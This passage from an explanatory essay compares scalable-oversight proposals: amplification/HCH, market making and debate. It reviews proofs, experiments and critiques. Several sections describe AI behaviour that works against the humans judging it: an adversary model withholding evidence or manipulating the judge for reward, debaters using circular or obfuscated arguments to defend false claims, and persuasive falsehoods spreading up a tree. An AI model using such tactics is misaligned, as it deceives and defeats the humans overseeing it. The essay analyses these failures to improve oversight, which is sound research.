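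| Task | GPT-5 reading directly | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| Questions that need several of 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91.3 | 92 | 92 |
| Labelling and counting the entries in a long list | 44 | 36 | 56 | 56.5 | 58 |
| Finding all pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58 | 65.5 | 76 |

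On the first two tasks, most of the improvement comes at depth 0, before there is any recursion. GPT-5 couldn't fit the 1,000 documents into its input, so the improvement there came from being able to search them. Recursion matters most for the pairs, where the work consists of many small, similar judgments.

Letting a model call copies of itself can also lower its score. For Qwen3-Coder, an open model, allowing one level of calls reduced the score on the code questions from 66 to 56 and made little difference on the documents. GPT-5 did worse on the code questions at depth 3 than at depth 2. The code questions require the model to understand how several files work together, so one possible explanation is that a copy that sees one file may not know what to look for. The scores alone don't establish this.

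Like most work of this kind, the method decomposes a question only while answering it, then discards the result. Zhang and colleagues did train one small model on 1,000 records of a larger model's work, which improved its scores by a median of 28%. But this training taught the model to handle the code and make calls, which corresponds to the predictor of H in the 2018 amplification system. Nothing in their method corresponds to M, which learns the combined answers. *Compositional Self-Improvement* is a closer test of amplification. In it, a combining rule that was sometimes wrong eventually made the model worse unless the researchers filtered its answers.

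### Measuring truth when nobody knows the answer

Someone who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out a wrong answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to estimate how often a model is right. It describes recursive decomposition as suited to tasks that are easy to decompose, and proposes its own method for questions that cross several specialities.

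Suppose M has to say why each of many trams was late, and the cause is always one of four: signals, vehicles, staffing or road traffic. For each tram, the researchers pick one of four specialists at random, one for each cause, and ask only whether the cause lies in their field. If the specialist says no, that rules out one of the three wrong answers, each with equal probability. So if M is wrong about that tram, there is a one in three chance that the specialist has ruled out M's answer. If specialists rule out M's answer for 10% of the trams where they say no, M must be wrong about 30% of those trams.

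In general, if there are K options and M avoids the excluded one in a share q of cases, its estimated accuracy is

$$(K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

In the example, this is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. At that accuracy, the estimate takes almost four times as many labels as it would if somebody knew the right answers.

This check could show that M had converged to falsehoods, which comparing M with Amp(M) can't do. It needs a complete list of options and specialists who never reject the right one. The question about the late trams can meet those conditions, but the choice between two designs can't, because no specialist's field contains half the answer.

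### Inventing a method nobody in the tree understands

MIRI, an AI safety research institute, published Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of Christiano's approach, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky imagines copies of a person who knows arithmetic and is clever enough to learn algebra in a day. Each copy exists for only one day, and he asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization.

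Hessian-free optimization is a way of training neural networks that uses curvature information without computing the full table of second derivatives. Yudkowsky chose it because it has no everyday metaphor. Someone can get a rough idea of a second derivative from a car's acceleration, but designing something with Hessian-free optimization requires an understanding of calculus, which nobody in the tree has enough time to learn.

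The group could simulate a machine that understands something its members don't, with each person applying one rule to one symbol. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks it defeats the purpose. He compares it to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules and produces Chinese replies. Yudkowsky argues that good people can't make the results of a machine good if they operate it without understanding it, just as the man can't use the replies to order the food he likes.

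The Turing machine proofs have the same limitation regarding truth. H can correctly answer every question of the form "What is in this cell after this step?", so local correctness holds and M converges to the truth about what the machine will print. If the machine prints "Build the tram", M will correctly output that the machine printed this. But H cannot correctly infer from this whether the city should build the tram unless H has reason to trust the machine.

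Christiano replied that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and that he hoped to build the group without introducing any of them. He was not assuming that good parts make a good whole, and he agreed that well-meaning people can carry out harmful optimisation without knowing it. He regarded the rest of the dispute as "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work", and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. He thought groups could do things that looked to him even harder than inventing the method.

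The experiments since then haven't settled this. They have involved finding, counting and checking, and none has required a group to develop a concept its members lacked. Training does give amplification an advantage over Yudkowsky's group, because M keeps what it has learned from round to round. H could ask M to explain calculus and get a better explanation every time. But H still has to understand enough calculus within one session to use it correctly.

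### Context that gets lost between the pieces

A critic argued in 2022 that experience with companies already shows how badly people factor problems. When a business owner and a lawyer work on a contract together, the owner knows the business and the lawyer knows the law. The critic expects that an owner with legal training would write a much better contract than the two of them together. Customers have tried to close this kind of gap for centuries, with plenty of money at stake.

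An engineer agreed in the comments. On his projects, the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and the best solution to a chip problem was sometimes to notice that the customer needed something else. Ten people could find such solutions if they kept explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not.

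A defender of amplification replied that, unlike a company's employees, the people in the HCH tree are all copies of one person, so they want the same things and don't compete for promotion. They can also work out once how to ask and answer questions carefully and use that method everywhere, whereas a company has to teach its methods to every new employee. And the tree can be vastly larger than any company.

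The critic found the point about shared methods the most convincing and wanted people to test it. He was less impressed by the other points, arguing that small firms where everyone gets on still have trouble coordinating, and that organisations usually get worse as they grow. Another commenter supported him with the example of a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. It became much easier when they put a price on each unit of infection risk and let everyone decide for themselves. Their difficulty had been finding out how much each activity would burden the others, which they couldn't learn from good intentions alone.

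Part of the objection concerns efficiency. Amplification has an advantage here because imaginary people don't need to be paid, and M learns to answer questions without them. Christiano and colleagues also point out that H may be able to decompose a question without seeing all the material, by asking M, which can read it. For example, H can ask about the largest risks of the design without reading every page.

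But lost context also makes answers false. The judge who read "kids" as schoolchildren had accurate quotes, but too few of them. To avoid such mistakes, H would have to know which missing facts could change the conclusion and ask about them. A human engineer learns which facts matter by being surprised over several months, and H may not have that much time.

### False answers that persuade

The critic also worried about persuasion. Someone deep in the tree might ignore the question and instead write back with a gripping argument that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. If the message convinces the person one level up, that person passes it on. In a big enough tree there will be many such messages, and the most convincing will reach the top whether or not they are true, even if nobody intends this.

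If the three premises of the proof hold, M can't keep persuading H of wrong answers, because correct answers spread up from the base questions regardless of M's earlier outputs. But persuasion becomes dangerous when M or H makes occasional mistakes.

Suppose H asks ten subquestions about every question, and one base answer in a thousand is a persuasive falsehood. If H rejects 80% of the falsehoods among the answers to the subquestions, the expected number that survive per answer doubles with each level, because each answer draws on ten others and a fifth of their falsehoods get through. After six levels, the chance that one reaches the top could be as high as 6.4%. If H rejects 95%, the expected number halves with each level, and the chance is below one in 60,000. This assumes that all falsehoods are equally persuasive. Since H rejects the less persuasive ones first, those that reach higher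 levels will be harder to reject.

The critic accepted that copies of a careful person would be on the lookout for this. But he added that most people probably believe their own copies would be, and that most of them are probably wrong. A commenter suggested letting the people in the tree run experiments, and the critic said this would make him a lot more optimistic. Experiments would help for the same reason edge lookups helped in the shortest-path task. H is less likely to accept a claim about how many passengers changed trains last Tuesday just because it sounds persuasive if H can count them.

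### Whether a small improvement each round is enough

Christiano and colleagues require only that in each round H with several copies of M does at least slightly better than one copy alone, so some of H's steps can be wrong. This answers much of the criticism about companies, since ten colleagues can waste half their time and still do slightly better than one of them.

However, M can improve steadily without converging to the truth. Suppose M gets 50% of its questions wrong at first, and then 35%, 27.5% and 23.75% in the following rounds. Amp(M) beats M every time, but the error rate approaches 20% rather than zero. This could happen if a fifth of the questions depend on disruption during construction, which H never asks about.

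Yudkowsky gave a similar example with a network that plays Go and finds somewhat better moves the longer it runs. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, run it for another 200 steps, and repeat. Without using the results of any games, this would improve the moves only until they were as good as the original network could ever find by running longer. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for an unlimited time. He expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each person had only a short time, but Yudkowsky doubted it.

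A stronger condition guarantees that the answers converge to the truth, even if the questions form cycles. Each round must remove at least a tenth of the remaining error, however small that error is. An error of 50% then falls below 1% within 38 rounds and continues towards zero. If imperfect copying adds 0.1 percentage points of error in every round, the error settles at 1% or less.

But when M has no errors left, the stronger condition requires H to make none either, because nine tenths of zero is zero. This is the same requirement as local correctness. A little help in each round is enough to produce a model that is better than H alone, perhaps much better. To reach the truth, however, H must still avoid double counting the vehicles when every figure M supplies is correct.

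## How debate and market making deal with circular arguments

Amplification doesn't reward any model for showing H that the upkeep figures already include the new vehicles. M only learns to copy H, so it copies the double counting too. Debate and market making both add a model that is rewarded for changing the human's mind, and this model might expose such mistakes, including circular arguments.

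Shah made his remark about convergence while comparing amplification with these two methods, and he was least hopeful about market making.

### Predicting where H will end up

Market making, which Hubinger proposed in *AI safety via market making*, trains two models. One, M, predicts what H will eventually think about a question. The other, Adv, writes arguments for H to read and receives more reward the further each argument moves M's prediction.

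Suppose the question is whether the tram costs less than the busway, and M predicts that H will end up 40% confident that it does. Adv points out that the busway costs more to maintain, and M raises its prediction to 70%. Adv then looks for another argument that will move the prediction up or down, and this continues until the prediction stops changing. Training penalises M for the gap between each prediction and H's final opinion. The designers then keep M and discard Adv. If all goes well, M can immediately give the opinion that H would hold after hearing every argument.

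The name "market making" comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the answer is yes. Someone who can raise the chance of a yes to 60% can buy shares before doing so and expect a 50% profit. If the price stays the same, presumably nobody can still move it.

Like M in amplification, Adv has to be myopic, optimizing only for the effect of its current argument. Otherwise it could get more reward by releasing its evidence in small pieces. Hubinger notes that this problem led Christiano to give up on a similar older idea, paying a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind.

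### Adding up a list

Shah first objected that market making can require much longer arguments than debate. Suppose H can add only two numbers at a time and has no reason to trust Adv. To convince H of the sum of a thousand numbers, Adv has to take H through 999 additions. A debate needs only about ten steps. If the claimed total is wrong, the claimed total for at least one half of the list must also be wrong, so the opponent can keep halving the list until the error is narrowed to a single number.

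Hubinger replied that Adv could quote M's predictions. H then listens to only two forms of argument. If the list has one number, Adv can show H that number. If it has more, Adv can report what M predicts for each half, and H adds the two predictions.

Suppose M predicts a total of 20 for the list 4, 7, 1, 6. If M also predicts 11 for the first half and 7 for the second, Adv can quote both figures. H adds them and gets 18, so M's prediction of 20 was wrong and Adv earns a reward for exposing the error.

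The proof is by induction on the length of the list. Suppose training has reached a point where no argument of either form would change M's answer. M must then be right about every list of one number, or Adv could change its answer by showing the number. Suppose M is also right about all lists with fewer than n numbers. For a list of n numbers, Adv can only quote two correct half-totals, and H adds them correctly. M must already give that sum, or Adv could change its answer. So M is right about lists of every length, without a long transcript.

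This argument is nearly the same as the convergence proof for amplification. Both work because every claim about a list rests on claims about shorter lists. If H also accepts arguments that don't lead to smaller claims, Adv can defend 8 − 5 = 2 by quoting M's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend 2 + 5 = 8 by quoting M's answer that 8 − 5 = 2. The proof also describes only the final state and doesn't show that training reaches it.

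H has to ignore every other form of argument too. Shah imagined that Adv shows H two numbers from a list of a hundred, 20 and 30, claims to have picked them at random, and concludes that the whole list adds up to about 2,500. In fact Adv picked two of the largest numbers, and the total is about 1,000. If this shifts H's answer even slightly, Adv has a reason to say it. Hubinger answered that some further argument should change H's mind back, such as a reminder to use the reliable method. Shah replied that this works only if all the arguments fit into the transcript.

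### Coins that Adv gains by hiding

Shah's coin example shows a different weakness. H counts the known heads and adds half the number of unseen coins. This guessing rule also leads amplification to a wrong answer. Suppose there are far more coins than rounds, and Adv shows H one randomly chosen coin per round. Each coin moves H's answer by 0.5, up for heads and down for tails, and M's prediction by almost as much, so Adv earns a reward in every round. If M reported the true number of heads from the start and never changed its answer, Adv would earn nothing.

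With so few rounds, M can't be both truthful and good at its task. If H sees ten coins out of a thousand, H's final answer is always between 495 and 505. If 600 coins landed heads, an M that predicts H accurately will still give an answer close to 500, because of a flaw in H's rule.

When there are enough rounds to show every coin, H can reach the truth, but Adv may earn more if H doesn't. Suppose there is one round and one coin, which landed heads. H answers 1 after seeing the coin and 0.5 otherwise. If Adv always shows the coin, M predicts 1 from the start, so showing it doesn't change the prediction and Adv earns nothing. If Adv shows it half the time, M's best first prediction is the average, 0.75. Showing the coin then raises the prediction by 0.25, and hiding it lowers the prediction by the same amount. Adv earns 0.25 either way, and M's first prediction is always wrong.

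Hubinger replied that an Adv like this isn't myopic in the sense he intended. It gains from hiding the coin because its habit of hiding coins has changed what M predicts. A properly myopic Adv would treat M as fixed and choose the best argument against it. If M answers 1 whatever Adv does, hiding the coin gains Adv nothing, so it has no reason to start hiding coins.

This reply seems only partly successful. If M always answers 1, Adv gains nothing by showing the coin either. If M has instead learned that H answers 0.5 without seeing the coin, hiding it moves M from 1 to 0.5, so even a myopic Adv gains immediately. Continuing until M's predictions settle, as Hubinger intends, would help because they could then account for the coin appearing later.

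Shah also asked how to train an Adv with this kind of myopia. Hubinger said rewarding one step at a time would at least avoid pushing it in the wrong direction. Guaranteeing myopia would require inspecting the models' internal workings, and he said it was "still pretty unknown" whether that would succeed.

Even if M's predictions settle, H may not have found the truth. A commenter pointed out that Adv's first message might manipulate H into ignoring everything that follows. M's prediction would then settle immediately.

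### Tests with language models

The published tests cover only part of this scheme. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) showed on a small scale that open language models can play the two roles, but had not yet implemented the training.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test with GPT, Qwen and Llama models on questions about facts, common sense and ethics. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and another copy argued for changing it. The exchange stopped after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers compared the accuracy of the first and final answers.

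The Qwen models improved by 6% to 10% on average, depending on the set of questions. The 8-billion-parameter model gained the most, 11% to 18%. The GPT and Llama models gained less on average, and both families got slightly worse on one set of ethics questions. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each lost accuracy on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes improved more over its own starting point.

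These results suggest that some models benefit from answering again after hearing an objection. They don't show what would happen if M and Adv trained against each other, because the researchers only gave the models instructions. The researchers also didn't use a human's final opinion as the target, and they assumed that both copies took part in good faith. The coin objection concerns what Adv would learn from its rewards, which this experiment didn't test.

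### A visible line of argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other in short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human then judges which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side wins exactly what the other loses.

Shah thought one could prove that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, converges to the equilibrium of such a game. At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Whether play converges depends on the training method. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players who always counter their opponent's last move cycle forever, although their average play settles down. An equilibrium is truthful only if honest arguments beat dishonest ones in front of this judge.

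Debate has an advantage against short circles because the judge sees the whole line of argument. If a debater defends Ann's honesty by citing Bob, and then Bob's by citing Ann, the opponent can point out that the argument has returned to its start. HCH lacks this safeguard unless each question comes with the list of questions above it.

If the circle is longer than the debate, the opponent can't show all of it. A commenter under *AI safety via market making* hoped that such a debate would end in a draw, so that the honest side at least wouldn't lose. The commenter also hoped that short debates could settle most questions people care about, and that a circular debater would lose to an opponent who said early that the debate couldn't be decided in the time allotted. The person who had raised the problem didn't see why these points should make anyone optimistic. The commenter then claimed only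 that debate has one more way to avoid circular arguments than amplification or market making.

### Paying to expand a claim

Another commenter suggested that debaters should have to give up part of their score to expand a claim, that is, to continue the debate with the claims beneath it. The commenter was probably Beth Barnes, since she and Christiano described the same rule later in 2020 in *Debate update*. They had run debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could keep asking the same question so that the debate never reached anything the judge understood.

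Under the new rule, both debaters say after each round whether they are willing to pay to continue. If neither is, the debate ends. If one is, that debater chooses which claim to expand. If both are, the system picks one of them at random to choose. By default, the judge trusts a claim only if the debaters agree on it or one of them has supported it down to something the judge can check.

Suppose a debater loses 1 point for each expansion and gains 10 for winning. The honest debater claims that five of eight coins landed heads, and the dishonest one disputes it. The honest debater expands three times, narrowing the dispute from eight coins to four, then two, then one, and the judge looks at that coin. The honest debater wins, with a net gain of 7 points.

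Suppose the dishonest debater has only a circular argument. The honest debater gives a different answer and doesn't give up a point to support it. If the dishonest debater doesn't give up a point either, the judge sees two unsupported answers and trusts neither. If it does, it loses a point each time it goes round the circle and never reaches anything the judge can check. An endless chain of different claims fails in the same way.

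The honest debater doesn't have to expose the circle, because the judge doesn't trust the circular claim to begin with. This resembles starting amplification with a model that answers "don't know". The person who raised the problem had at first thought that the honest debater would have to expose the circle, and that the rule would penalize it for doing so.

The doubter then asked how the judge should decide if the two sides disagree and neither pays. The reply was that an honest debater with a good argument would pay. That settles the matter when such an argument exists, but if the true answer has no finite argument, or only one that costs more to expand than winning is worth, the debate ends in a draw. With the figures above, defending an argument twenty levels deep would cost 20 points and win back only 10. The fee therefore has to be small compared with the prize, and no fixed fee is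 small enough for chains of every length. The doubter still found the proposal promising, partly because it treats endless arguments the same way as circular ones.

### Bad arguments and their defeaters

Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) tries to justify debate without assuming that true answers have trees of checkable claims. It assumes instead that every bad argument has a defeater, meaning an explanation, acceptable to a human, of why the argument is bad. A defeater can itself be a bad argument, in which case it has a defeater too.

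In Demski's version of debate, the judge scores every reply. A debater gets 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument and loses 2 points when the opponent's next reply seems to defeat its own. Conceding earns nothing. Suppose a debater makes a false reply, and there is a probability p that the debate ends before the opponent can answer. If an honest opponent always defeats false replies, the expected score is

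$$1 - 2(1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

The expected score is negative whenever p is below one half, so the debater does better to concede. If a defeated debater lost only 1 point, the expected score would be p, and a debater with nothing honest left to say would do better to lie and hope for the last word.

The argument assumes that honest replies will not be defeated. Shah asked what would happen if every argument, even an honest one, had a reply that seemed to defeat it. A debater who had just heard a lie could earn a point by refuting it, but would then lose 2 points if the opponent dishonestly defeated the refutation. Refuting the lie raises the debater's expected score only if the opponent succeeds less than half the time. Otherwise the first debater lies and the second concedes.

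Shah argued that no scoring rule could then make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game would distinguish true arguments from false ones. Demski accepted this in an edit to the post and conceded that it offers little reason to prefer his scoring to the usual zero-sum kind. He still hoped that false defeaters would be harder to find during training, even if they always exist.

Demski's approach therefore still has the problem of endless chains. If each argument has another that defeats it, and so on forever, we can consistently accept every second argument, starting from either the first or the second. Dung's condition for a unique outcome excludes exactly such sequences. There must be some honest arguments that no reply defeats, just as amplification needs some questions that H can answer alone.

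### Errors that nobody can find

An argument can also be free of circles and valid at every step, yet contain a false claim that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They found it while running tests in which people debated physics problems.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing the factors. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it is prime, because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which. The dishonest debater can divide the range again whichever claim the honest debater expands.

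Barnes and Christiano also give a method of arguing for any false claim F. The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true, then claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody knows which, because nobody knows whether A is true. The debater can support "A" in the same way, by choosing another uncertain statement B and claiming "if B, then A" and "if the previous claim is true, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these is false, depending on B. Supporting "if A, then F" similarly brings the total to four claims, one of which is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checks a hundred of them at random will miss it about 90% of the time.

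To the judge, a long honest argument looks much like an obfuscated one. In both cases, one side says the argument is sound, the other says it has a flaw somewhere, and nearly every step anyone checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool people in practice, because the honest argument looks so different. But for every physics problem they studied, they could, as far as they could tell, construct obfuscated arguments indistinguishable from honest ones. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive several flaws.

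The same problem affects amplification, even without a dishonest party. If H looks for factors of RSA-2048 by halving the range, as with 8,051, exact copying would give the right answer after about a thousand rounds. But there are more than $10^{308}$ questions about single numbers, and no known pattern lets M answer them all without factoring the number. A real M would learn to answer "no factor here" for almost every range, which is almost always correct, and H would conclude that the number is prime. A reply under Barnes and Christiano's post describes this problem as a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. People might have to unpack the entire tree to tell such a decomposition from a good one.

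### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the honest side no longer has to locate the error. One model, the prover, answers the question and splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, and picks a subclaim for the next round. Each round goes one level down, and after a fixed number of rounds a human judges a claim directly, so an argument can't go in a circle forever.

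Suppose a dishonest prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the possible factors into four ranges. The estimator answers that exactly one of the four subclaims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with its knowledge that the number isn't prime, and it makes each subclaim 75% likely to be true. The prover has to bet against one of these estimates. If it bets that 75% is too low and the truth is revealed, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 once in four. On average it gains nothing, because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

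The theorem has one part for honest provers and one for dishonest ones. It uses a number ρ that measures how sensitive each step is to errors. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If the debate has d levels below the original question, an honest prover expects to earn at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

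against any estimator. This part requires a ρ-stable decomposition in which the prover can answer every subclaim. (The proof allows both conditions to fail on a small share of questions.)

The other part says that for any prover, however dishonest, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward down to

$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where η is a small number that more computation can reduce. This needs neither stability nor a prover who can answer the subclaims. If the conditions for honest provers fail, the method may therefore reject a true answer, but it doesn't reward false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect, and the version of July 2026 corrects this.

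Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. If the claim is only that most studies support the drug, ρ is 4, however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs all of its q subclaims to be true, a single error overturns it, and ρ is q. Counting coins exactly by halving the list is such a case, with ρ and q both equal to 2, so the new method has no advantage on the example where amplification works best.

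When ρ is much smaller than q, the method can save a lot of training. With q = 10 subclaims per step, five levels and ρ = 4, training gets a useful signal after about $4^5$ debates, or roughly a thousand, instead of $10^5$. But the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is over a billion for q = 10. The theorem is therefore most practical when steps have few subclaims, which leaves less room for ρ to be much smaller than q.

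The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists, not that training would find one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting estimates against the true answers, which nobody has for hard questions. One group that tried to train language models with this method reported a failure and attributed it to a mismatch between the theorem's guarantees and how such models learn.

Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), was impressed by the mathematics. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. That seems reasonable, because the theorem shows how to avoid rewarding such arguments, but true answers whose only known arguments are unstable still go unrewarded.

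### A known target without an opponent

One commenter in the 2020 thread saw it as an advantage of amplification that people know it should converge to HCH. HCH can therefore be studied without training anything, as in the example of the H who guesses at the unseen coins. With market making, the result also depends on which arguments Adv can find and what it gains by withholding them.

People had also hoped to use HCH as the target for debate. If a tree of people can work out an answer, debaters could use the same tree as their argument, so any trust in HCH would carry over to debate. But debaters can choose circular arguments that no sensible H would use, and in the thread this seemed to mean that trust in HCH would not carry over. The payment rule may fix this for answers with short enough arguments.

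Amplification doesn't reward anyone for exposing a circle. If H keeps turning 100 + 100 into 2 × 100 and back, M copies the answers and gets no reward for pointing this out. Designers could add a critic that is rewarded for tracing H's subquestions back to the original question. M answers without showing any subquestions, so the critic would need to get them elsewhere, perhaps from a second model like the one that predicted H's decisions in the 2018 experiments. H could read the critic's report before answering, and M could still train only by imitation. Such a critic could expose the circle between the two questions in two steps, but it couldn't find the one false claim among 1,024 that aren't circular.
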